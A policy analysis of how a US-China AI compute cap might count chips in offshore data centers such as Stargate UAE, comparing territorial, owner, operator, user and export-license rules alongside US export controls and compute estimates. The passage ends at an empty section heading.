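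Inspectors would identify the operator from service contracts, staffing and who holds the administrator passwords, but these may point to different companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that US officials changed one export program because different companies may own a data center, guard it, own its chips, protect its software and use its computing power. The definition Richardson and colleagues use also covers cloud providers, so two companies could qualify as operators at one site. A treaty could define the operator as the company that can cut off a customer's access, but several companies might be able to do that at a shared site such as the Abu Dhabi campus.

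### User counting

OpenAI can train or run the same model on a chip in Abu Dhabi as on a chip in Texas. If a cap is meant to limit how much AI each country's companies can develop and run, both chips should count toward the US total. Of the four rules, only user counting directly serves that purpose.

It also requires the most sensitive evidence. Inspectors would need customer contracts, proof of who controls each customer, and logs of how much capacity each customer used. Cloud companies treat much of this as confidential, and a customer may rent its capacity to someone else. The country a data center counts against can also change overnight when one customer replaces another.

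The treaty would also have to define "user". An Emirati ministry might send questions to an OpenAI model that runs on chips OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi. If the ministry were the user, those chips would not count toward the US total. Neither would chips in Texas used to answer questions from India. Heim and colleagues distinguish companies that rent out raw computing power from services that give people access to a finished model, and they don't define those services as compute providers. A treaty could similarly treat the company that rents chips from a provider as the user and ignore the people who send it questions. OpenAI would then be the user of the Abu Dhabi chips, and the ministry would be a user only of chips it rented itself.

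### Counting by export license

A weaker claim is that a chip should count toward the country that licenses its export. Advanced American chips reach Saudi Arabia only with the US government's permission, so a Chinese negotiator might argue that the United States is responsible for the computing capacity there. The evidence would be easy to find in US license files.

But licensing the sale of a chip doesn't give a country the right to use it. If chips counted toward the country that licensed their sale, the US total would include a Saudi data center that runs only Saudi work and any Nvidia chips that American officials allowed China to buy. The US total would approach the world total. In every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips, at least some were designed in America.

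Export license records would also be incomplete. G42 can currently import chips for OpenAI without a license, so a rule that assigned chips strictly by license would miss Stargate UAE. For Chinese-made chips, it is unclear which state's permission matters, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Export licenses would therefore work better as a check on other records than as a way to assign chips.

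### Three levels of compute sovereignty

The nearest scholarly framework is in Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). The paper divides compute sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the computing power it depends on, into three levels: the amount of AI compute on the country's territory, the nationality of the data center owners, and the nationality of the chip suppliers. The researchers examined nine leading public cloud providers, with about 70 percent of the global market, and found that which countries have compute sovereignty depends on the level.

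The territory level matches territorial counting, and the provider level comes closest to owner counting. The chip-maker level resembles the export-license claim, because the chip maker's home government often controls its exports. Hawkins and colleagues have no separate level for users, which makes sense in a study of sovereignty because a company that rents chips has little control over them. For example, the UAE could order G42 to cut off OpenAI, and OpenAI would immediately lose the capacity.

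American negotiators could therefore argue against user counting on the grounds that a rented chip in Abu Dhabi is less dependable than one in Texas and should count for less. This is a fair point about long-term security but a weak reason to leave the chip out altogether, because OpenAI gets the full benefit of it until someone cuts off access. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the most relevant level depends on a government's goal. Location or ownership is most relevant if the government is worried about being cut off, and use is most relevant if it is worried about what a rival's companies can compute this year.

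### Four data centers under each rule

The table applies the rules to four data centers. It assumes that only the United States and China have joined the treaty, so a chip that counts toward the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Malaysia counts toward neither cap. For simplicity, it also assumes that Microsoft and Humain own and run their sites, and that a Malaysian company owns and runs the one that the Chinese firm rents.

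| Rule | Stargate UAE | Microsoft cloud region, UAE | Humain site selling to Saudi customers | Malaysian site rented by a Chinese firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Owner | Neither if G42 owns the chips; US if Oracle does | US | Neither | Neither |
| Operator | Disputed: G42 shares the work with US companies | US | Neither | Neither |
| User | US, with OpenAI as the user | Split by customers' home countries | Neither | China |
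| Export license | US, if exemptions also count | US | US | US |

Humain's site counts toward neither cap under any of the four main rules. This is reasonable for a Saudi company serving Saudi customers, even though it leaves some of the world's compute uncapped. The export-license claim can produce a very bad result, as with the Malaysian site, where compute that serves a Chinese company would count against the US cap.

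Owner counting would put Microsoft's whole cloud region in the US total. User counting would include only the capacity that Microsoft and other American companies use, so an Emirati bank's share would count toward neither cap. The United States would therefore gain from user counting in this case, though it would lose from it at Stargate UAE.

### Chips that count twice or not at all

Double counting happens when a treaty combines several tests or the two governments apply different ones. Suppose Microsoft owns 100,000 H100e in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese company. If the treaty covers chips that a country's companies "own or use", the same 100,000 H100e count toward both the US and Chinese totals.

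The two countries might accept this if they worried more about leaving chips out of the count than about getting an accurate total. But business decisions in each country would use up some of the other's allowance, and American cloud companies would have a reason to turn away Chinese customers.

A cap has gaps when it assigns chips to a country based on one company but a different company benefits from them. Under owner counting, chips that G42 owns and OpenAI uses count toward neither country's cap, and the same is true of chips that a Malaysian company owns and a Chinese company rents.

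The parties could prevent double counting by applying the tests in a set order. For example, a chip in the United States or China could count against the country it is in, and a chip anywhere else could count against its user's country. A Chinese company renting chips in Texas would then add to the US total, and one renting chips in Malaysia would add to China's. Chips used by Saudi or Emirati companies in their own countries would count against neither cap.

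### How to split a shared data center

If several customers share a data center, negotiators could divide its capacity by how much each one has reserved or by the computing time each one uses. For example, OpenAI might reserve half of a site with 100,000 H100e, a Chinese company 20 percent, and Emirati companies another 20 percent, with the rest unsold. Counting by reservation would then add 50,000 H100e to the US total and 20,000 to China's.

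For a count by time, inspectors would use chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one H100e available for one hour. A country's share would be:

site capacity × chip-hours used by its companies ÷ all chip-hours available

This site provides 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If OpenAI used 54 million of them, its share would be 25,000 H100e, half of what it had reserved.

Reservations suit a cap on installed stock better than chip-hours do, because they measure what a company could use at any time. Chip-hours suit a cap on annual use. Averages over a long period also hide short bursts. A company that rented 120,000 H100e for one month and nothing for the rest of the year would average only 10,000, but it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in that month, under the same training assumptions as before. A stock cap could account for such bursts by counting the highest monthly reservation.

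The unsold 10,000 H100e also need to count toward some country. If they don't, an operator can keep spare chips ready for a favored customer. Counting them toward the operator's home country would prevent this for American and Chinese operators, but not at a site run by an Emirati company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

American export law has already dealt with part of this problem. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, aimed to let American developers build large clusters abroad while keeping most of their capacity in the United States and allied countries. The full text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), acknowledges that developers may need these clusters to keep the country's lead in AI.

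An American company could apply for a status called Universal Validated End User and then build data centers in most of the world without separate licenses. In return, BIS would have held it to three limits:

- No more than 50 percent of its AI computing power could be outside the United States.
- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and 18 allied countries and partners.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any single country outside that group.

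The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentioned only the 7 percent limit, and its wording could suggest that the limit covered all foreign countries together. The rule's text applied the limit to each country separately.

To calculate the shares, a company would have used owner counting, adding up the TPP of the advanced chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. A company with 1 million H100e could have put up to 70,000 in the UAE, which was not among the 18. Finland was among them, so a data center there would only have had to fit within the 50 percent limit. An American company would have needed about 29 million H100e worldwide to own the completed Stargate UAE, which is expected to have 2,021,000 H100e.

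The rule also had a way to avoid double counting. Companies without special status could together buy up to about 50,000 advanced chips for each country outside the allied group, or twice that if the host government signed an agreement with Washington. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 chips did not count toward this allowance, according to the White House. Chips that an American company exported under its universal status did not count toward it either, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A Microsoft chip in the UAE would therefore have counted toward Microsoft's worldwide shares, while a larger order by an Emirati company without special status would have counted toward the UAE's allowance.

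For training the most advanced closed models, the rule considered location and the customer's headquarters as well as ownership. Companies with validated status needed permission to train such models outside the allied group, or to rent out computing power for that training to companies based outside it. The rule also required companies to report twice a year how many chips they had at each site, including chips they had lost, moved or resold. Treaty inspectors would need much the same information.

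All these percentages were shares of a company's own worldwide capacity, so they did not cap the American total, and a company could build more abroad by building more at home. The government never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). It was formally withdrawn in November 2026, as part of a rule that classifies offshore compute by its customers.

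### The November 2026 remote-access rule

BIS released the new rule on 16 November and expected it to take effect three days later. Under its main test, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

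Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The chips themselves would draw only about half a megawatt, and a data center has to draw about 10 megawatts before satellites can reliably detect it, so BIS will have to rely on customer records.

A Chinese company cannot stay under the threshold just by spreading its work over several buildings, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share computing resources or workloads. If a company rents 300 H100s at each of three linked sites, the total is about 14.2 million TPP and the supplier needs a license. The rule also counts indirect access, such as renting through an intermediary.

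Suppliers must obtain records of how the data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control them. If a data center can't or won't give enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a license is necessary, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The obligation continues after delivery, so a data center that buys chips for local customers needs BIS's authorization to later rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

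The main exemption from the data-center test lets Chinese companies rent capacity that they use only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products or videos, if someone files the required information with BIS. Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license, so their deadline is 17 February 2027 if the rule took effect on schedule. BIS will decide applications case by case. Legal 500 notes that the rule does not explain what happens to a data center that applies in time but has no answer by the deadline.

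Another part of the rule favors American companies. It adds a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the transactions appear in monthly reports. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without the new country license, but a Malaysian company needs one. The exemption does not let Microsoft rent those chips to a Chinese company above the 12 million threshold. The same limit applies to G42, even though it is on the approved list for the UAE.

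### Could Washington reject user counting for its own companies?

China could cite the November rule to argue that if the United States treats chips a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as Chinese access, it should treat chips OpenAI rents in Abu Dhabi as American access. It is hard to see why foreign ownership and location should matter in Abu Dhabi if they don't in Malaysia.

BIS took a similar approach in January 2026, when it made it easier to license chips such as Nvidia's H200 for export to China but kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies in third countries. Washington would also find it hard to dismiss the November rule as the work of a technical office, because BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Treasury Secretary Bessent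 has also been one of the main American voices on the talks with China.

An export control differs from a treaty cap, though, because it is meant to deny goods to a rival and so naturally applies to only one side. The 12 million threshold determines when a supplier needs a license, and nobody adds the rented chips to a Chinese national total. A cap would need a count that both sides accepted, and they could define it however they liked, without being bound by US export law.

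The legal basis for the rule is also in dispute. BIS used to advise that its export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider shipped nothing to the user. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that BIS now says a 2023 rule already barred such rentals to Chinese companies. A court could reject that view, which would weaken the precedent, although the US government's policy preference would still be clear.

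American negotiators could also point to the AI Diffusion Rule, which measured American companies' foreign capacity by ownership, so chips that OpenAI rented from G42 would not have counted as OpenAI's. But China could reply that the United States never enforced that rule and withdrew it in the same document that restricted Chinese renting.

These answers mean Washington has no legal duty to accept user counting, but its bargaining position depends on what it wants from the cap. If it insists that Chinese rentals in Malaysia count toward China's total, it will struggle to keep OpenAI's rentals in Abu Dhabi out of its own. It could avoid this contradiction if it proposed territorial counting for both countries and kept restricting Chinese rentals through export controls. American companies could then use offshore chips without limit, while Chinese companies would need a license to use more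 than about 750 H100s at any one data center or group of linked ones.

That position would last only as long as the export controls did, and China would most likely want relief from them in return for a cap. If Washington gave up the remote-access rule as part of that deal, territorial counting would let Chinese firms rent computing power in Malaysia outside the cap, just as American firms could in the Gulf. The United States would then have its own reason to prefer user counting.

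## How much does the counting rule change each side's total?

Switching from territorial to user counting would add about 28 percent to China's total and perhaps 12 percent to the American total. The Chinese figure comes from an estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The American figure is a rough guess, and the true number could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 20 percent.

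So far, counting data centers in the Gulf would add very little to the US total. The first two buildings of Stargate UAE should hold less than 1 percent as much compute as the United States has at home. The later phases could matter much more, especially if the cap is low.

### The sum in invented units

Every counting rule leads to the same kind of sum:

country's total = sum over all sites of (site's compute × share the rule assigns to that country)

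The share is always 1 or 0 under territorial counting, but it can be a fraction under user counting because customers from several countries may use the same site.

Suppose, using invented figures, that American companies use 100 units of compute at home and 20 abroad, while Chinese companies use 15 at home and 5 abroad. Territorial counting gives 100 for the US and 15 for China, and user counting gives 120 and 20. User counting raises China's total by a third and the US total by a fifth, so the US lead shrinks from 6.7 times China's total to 6 times.

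Now suppose the treaty caps both countries at 60 units. Under territorial counting, American companies give up 40 units at home and keep their 20 abroad, which leaves them 80. Under user counting, they keep only 60, wherever the chips are. China is below the cap under both rules, so it gives up nothing.

The 20-unit difference is the compute American companies have abroad. It stays the same whatever the cap, so it matters more when the cap is low. Territorial counting would let them use a fifth more than user counting would under a cap of 100, and twice as much under a cap of 20.

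If the treaty instead froze each country at its current total, the counting rule would make no difference on the first day, because everyone could keep what they had. But under territorial counting, companies from both countries could keep adding capacity abroad.

### Compute by location

The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) reports that chip makers sold about that much from 2022 through 2025. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You 2026) gave the same figure for the world in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in the year to November 2026, which would bring the total to about 52 million by the end of 2026.

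This projection could easily be wrong by a third. If the 20 million figure is for May 2026 rather than the end of 2025, the same growth rate gives about 35 million. The total would be about 66 million if capacity instead grew 3.3 times a year, the average since 2022 in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

Epoch AI also estimates where the chips are, using customs records and domestic production data. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying these shares to the projected world total gives about 37 million H100e in the United States and 5 million in China at the end of 2026.

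The other 18 percent, or about 9 million H100e, is in the rest of the world. This includes the Gulf, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia, but Epoch AI's headline figures don't list the Gulf separately. Stargate UAE doesn't add anything to the Gulf's share yet.

Customs records can put chips in the wrong country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. An estimate based on the Malaysian records would overcount the chips in Malaysia.

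Some chips are also in transit or in storage. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to the mainland. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so the stockpile equals more than a tenth of the estimated 5 million H100e in China. A treaty would have to specify whether Hong Kong counts as part of China and whether a cap on installed stock includes chips in a warehouse.

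China's own figures are lower. A Chinese industry official put the country's AI compute at 2,592 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second) at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, published by the Bulgarian outlet Pogled.info. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier national total in 16-bit operations. If the new figure also counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 2.6 million H100e, half the estimate based on Epoch AI's share. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the official count may leave out smuggled chips and Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed.

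### Compute by owner and user

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is about 14 million H100e, almost the same as the amount in the United States at the time. American companies could still own a lot of compute abroad, because the 71 percent leaves out smaller American owners and some of the chips in the United States belong to foreign companies. To measure what American companies own abroad, researchers would need to know each chip's owner and location.

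The ownership data come mainly from chip makers' sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* acknowledges several gaps:

- It doesn't track where the chips are or who uses them.
- It leaves out smuggled chips and inventory that chip makers haven't sold.
- It may credit one company with chips that it owns jointly with investors or a data center developer.
- It can count chips weeks or months before they are running.

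Smuggling matters most for the Chinese total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Legal imports and domestic production came to about 1.2 million. Chinese companies therefore owned between 1.5 and 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025, and a count based on legal sales would probably miss about a third of that compute.

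Counting data centers instead of sales doesn't solve this problem. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on large clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. It left planned Chinese sites out of its projections.

There is less data on users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers in December 2025. OpenAI used the most, at about 1.7 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Adding the central estimates for Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI brings the total to 6.1 million H100e. That total is a minimum for the US under user counting, because it leaves out every other American company that uses AI chips.

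OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it mostly from American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so counting chips by user instead of by owner would reassign these chips from one American company to another and leave the US total unchanged. The total would change only when an American company rents from a foreign owner, as OpenAI probably will from G42.

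In April 2026, two analysts separately estimated how much compute Chinese users had access to, and didn't share their results until both had finished. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and got about 2.7 million H100e. The other estimated how much compute China's AI workloads would need, and got 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* notes that both estimates could contain errors that happen to cancel out.

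| Measure | Date | Million H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Located in the United States | End of 2026 | 37 | 25–48 |
| Located in China | End of 2026 | 5 | 2.6–6.6 |
| Located elsewhere, including the Gulf | End of 2026 | 9 | 6–12 |
| Owned by five US hyperscalers | End of 2025 | 14 | – |
| Owned by Chinese companies | End of 2025 | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Used by five US AI developers | December 2025 | 6.1 | – |
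| Used by Chinese companies | April 2026 | 2.7–2.8 | – |

The ranges for 2026 reflect the different growth assumptions, and the low end for China is the official figure.

These differences in method explain why published comparisons of the two countries vary so much. Epoch AI's location shares imply that the United States has about 7 times as much compute as China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at roughly 16. King projects that Chinese-owned compute in 2026 will be less than 5 percent of American-owned compute, which implies a ratio of more than 20. The gap between 7 and 20 can't be attributed to the counting rule alone, because the estimates also cover different chips and periods.

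### How much compute does China rent abroad?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, Business Standard reported. ServerNews's Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the quantities behind these shares. In 2026, remote access supplies 1 million of China's about 4.6 million H100 equivalents (H100e), or 22 percent. By the end of 2027, it would supply 2.8 million of 8.8 million, or 32 percent.

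IFP added up compute from chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. Smuggled chips are hard to count, and cloud companies don't usually publish their customer lists. The press accounts give no error range, but it must be wide. If IFP's count of the chips inside China were off by 1 million H100e, for example, the 2026 share could be anywhere from 18 to 28 percent.

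ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives a similar estimate of about a fifth for November 2026. In April, ChinaTalk put the share at more than a third, but it has since built a new model, so the lower number doesn't mean that Chinese companies now rent less. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of China's compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e.

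Data on individual sites also suggest that the amount is large. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e of new capacity between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese.

Much less is known about Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks this probably happens, but that Chinese companies prefer to rent in other countries because Washington can gather intelligence more easily on US soil. King estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 were available for rent, so Chinese customers could easily go unnoticed. User counting would move any H100e that Chinese companies rent in the United States from the US total to China's.

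IFP made its forecast before the November 2026 rule on remote access. If the rule stopped all of China's offshore renting, China would have 6 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. If the rule kept renting at its 2026 level, China would have 7 million, with 14 percent coming from remote access. Chinese companies could replace some of the lost capacity at home, but probably not much with domestic chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

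Early signs suggest that the rule is working. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centers have spare capacity. Some of the decline in access may have started earlier, because Oracle canceled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November after US officials expressed concern.

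The exemption for recommender systems could weaken the rule considerably. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. If BIS accepts that ByteDance uses those chips only to recommend videos, much of China's rented compute could stay where it is. ChinaTalk also says that the rule doesn't currently cover data centers in the United States, so some Chinese customers might move there.

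### The same sum with real estimates

For China, IFP's figures give 3.6 million H100e at home and 1 million abroad. The home figure is lower than the 5 million based on Epoch AI's share, but it comes from the same source as the rental figure, so the two are comparable.

The United States has 37 million H100e at home. About 9 million H100e are outside the United States and China, and Chinese companies rent about 1 million of them, so American companies can't be using more than about 8 million. A middle guess is 4.5 million. This assumes that American companies use 48 percent of the compute outside both countries, because Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate that share of foreign data center investment. Their study measured investment by operator rather than chips by user, so the guess could be far off.

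The calculation also assumes that American companies use all the computing power in the United States and Chinese companies use all of it in China. The equal cap of 20 million is an invented figure.

| | Invented units | Late 2026, million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| US companies, at home and abroad | 100 and 20 | 37 and 4.5 |
| Chinese companies, at home and abroad | 15 and 5 | 3.6 and 1 |
| Territorial totals, US to China | 100 to 15 | 37 to 3.6 |
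| User totals, US to China | 120 to 20 | 41.5 to 4.6 |
| Equal cap | 60 | 20 |
| US companies keep, territorial counting | 80 | 24.5 |
| US companies keep, user counting | 60 | 20 |

As in the invented example, user counting raises both totals but slightly lowers the ratio between them, from about 10:1 to 9:1. A cap of 20 million would cut what American companies can use by 41 percent under territorial counting and by 52 percent under user counting. Both cuts are large, so at this level the size of the cap matters more than the counting rule.

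With a cap of 5 million H100e, close to what China has now, American companies could use 9.5 million under territorial counting but only 5 million under user counting. Chinese companies could use 6 million under territorial counting if they expanded to the cap at home and kept renting 1 million abroad.

### How large would the Gulf have to be?

Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to hold 253,000 H100e, about 0.7 percent of the compute in the United States at the end of 2026, or between 0.5 and 1 percent given the uncertainty in the US figure. At the current growth rate, the United States adds that much in less than three days.

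If US compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will reach about 97 million H100e by January 2028. The full gigawatt of Stargate UAE would equal about 2 percent of that total.

The 5 GW campus has no completion date. If the other 4 GW held as many chips per megawatt as Epoch AI expects in the later buildings of Stargate UAE, the campus would have about 10.9 million H100e. Comparing sites by electricity avoids guessing how fast future chips will be. ChinaTalk cites an expected 56 GW of US data center capacity by the end of 2026, and 5 GW is 9 percent of that. If US capacity doubled before the campus was finished, the figure would be about 4.5 percent. The campus would be a larger share of AI capacity alone, since the 56 GW presumably includes ordinary data centers.

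All these percentages assume that the United States keeps building, but a cap would stop or slow that growth. The table therefore compares the Gulf sites with the cap itself. The first cap would freeze the United States at its current level, and the other two are the invented caps from above.

| Site | H100e | Share of a 37 million cap | Share of a 20 million cap | Share of a 5 million cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
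| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 5% |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | 2,021,000 | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| Abu Dhabi campus, 5 GW | About 10.9 million | 29% | 54% | 217% |

As a rule of thumb, Gulf compute is negligible below about 5 percent of the cap and decisive above about 25 percent. Estimates of US compute are uncertain by far more than 5 percent, so a smaller amount would fall within the margin of error. An extra 25 percent is less than three months of growth at today's rate, but it would be a lasting advantage under a cap that stops everyone else from growing. By this standard, the first two buildings barely matter under any of the three caps. The full gigawatt would be decisive only under the lowest cap, and the whole campus would be decisive under all three.

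Gulf compute also looks much larger next to China's total than next to the US total. Under IFP's forecast, China would have 6 million H100e on its own territory at the end of 2027. Stargate UAE alone would have a third of that a few days later, and the finished campus would exceed the 8.8 million H100e IFP forecast for China's entire supply, including rented and smuggled chips.

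## Would China accept a cap that left these data centers out?

China would probably reject a cap that excluded the chips American companies use abroad but included the ones Chinese companies rent there. It might accept a cap that excluded both, particularly if Washington let Chinese companies keep renting. Both judgments are inferences. China's ministries have repeatedly protested US chip controls, but in their main protests they haven't mentioned a compute cap or said whose total a data center in Abu Dhabi should count toward. Chinese officials or scholars may have discussed the question elsewhere.

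### What Beijing has said about chips abroad

In May 2025, a few days after Trump attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus, China's Commerce Ministry responded to a reporter's question about American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to People's Daily Online, which republished the statement, the ministry accused Washington of interfering even when Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China. The statement did not mention the Gulf, but that means little because the reporter had asked only about the chip guidance.

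Two days later the ministry added that the same guidance deprived other countries of their right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'*. After saying this, Beijing could hardly demand that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have less compute. It could still ask for OpenAI's share of a Gulf site to count toward the US total, since that would limit an American company without limiting Emirati ones.

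China's reaction to the November 2026 remote-access rule is more revealing, because that rule depends on who uses a chip as well as where it is. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for a country applying its laws to conduct in other countries. The Commerce Ministry complained that Washington was interfering in trade between Chinese and third-country companies. It threatened countermeasures but also asked for talks, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports.

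These protests are consistent with two opposite positions on a cap. China could insist that both countries count chips by user, since Washington already looks at who the user is when the user is Chinese. Or it could hold that data centers in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi are a matter for the host country, whoever rents them.

The second position fits China's general principles better. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says countries have the right to exercise jurisdiction over the digital infrastructure on their own territory, which China calls cyber sovereignty. China's domestic AI rules are also based on territory. They apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk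 looks different from America's* in The Indian Express.

But a treaty would need China's consent, whereas Washington imposed the November rule on its own. Beijing could therefore keep objecting to long-arm jurisdiction and still accept user counting, as long as it applied to both countries.

### Why leaving them out could sink a deal

Beijing says it wants arms control to be fair and nondiscriminatory, and the white paper opposes "political coercion, exceptionalism, and double standards". These words alone are very weak evidence of what China would accept, because Chinese officials use them about almost every American measure. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Ministry called another set of chip restrictions "discriminatory", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*.

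A cap that left out American offshore compute would strengthen the complaint. The November rule already limits what Chinese companies can rent while exempting companies with American parents from its new country licenses, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. If a treaty did the same, Chinese negotiators would have to go home and defend an agreement that treated Chinese companies worse than their American competitors.

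In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development if the terms leave it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten throttling, presumably of China's AI development, to encourage a mutual deal. Equal ceilings would seem to meet the Chinese objection, unless American companies could add chips in the Gulf without using any of their allowance and Chinese companies had no similar outlet. American companies could then build up more compute than Chinese companies under the same ceiling.

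Some Chinese advisers seem to suspect that arms control with the United States is a trap. In the Townhall opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, the writer recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long Washington and Moscow took to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark, reported by an American who favors a deal, so it cannot establish what the Chinese leadership thinks. An adviser who thinks this way would look hard for exceptions that favored the United States.

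#### Nuclear weapons outside the owner's territory

China objects to American nuclear weapons in other countries. Under nuclear sharing, some NATO allies host American bombs and train to deliver them in a war. The white paper calls on the countries concerned to stop deploying nuclear weapons abroad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Without naming the United States, the ministry demanded that the weapons go "back to its own territory as soon as possible". It also opposed building infrastructure for nuclear weapons in other countries.

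A Chinese negotiator could fairly easily apply the same logic to a compute cap, arguing that an American company's chips in Abu Dhabi are still American compute, just as an American bomb in Europe is still American. The Soviet Union made a similar complaint about American aircraft in Europe.

The nuclear analogy has limits. The US military controls its bombs, but G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will use. China also gives up nothing by making the nuclear demand. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* points out that China's white papers of 1995, 2005 and 2025 all commit it never to deploy nuclear weapons abroad. With compute, the principle China asked for would also apply to its own companies in Malaysia and Indonesia.

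China's objection to the submarine agreement between Australia, Britain and the United States is a closer parallel to a site like Humain's, where the partner ends up with the equipment. The agreement would give Australia naval reactors and weapons-grade uranium. China argues in the white paper that the transfer undermines the NPT and that the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency should decide by consensus how to safeguard the material. Beijing might similarly ask for a say over large American chip transfers to friendly states, even if it agreed that the chips belonged to the recipient.

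#### American descriptions of Gulf compute

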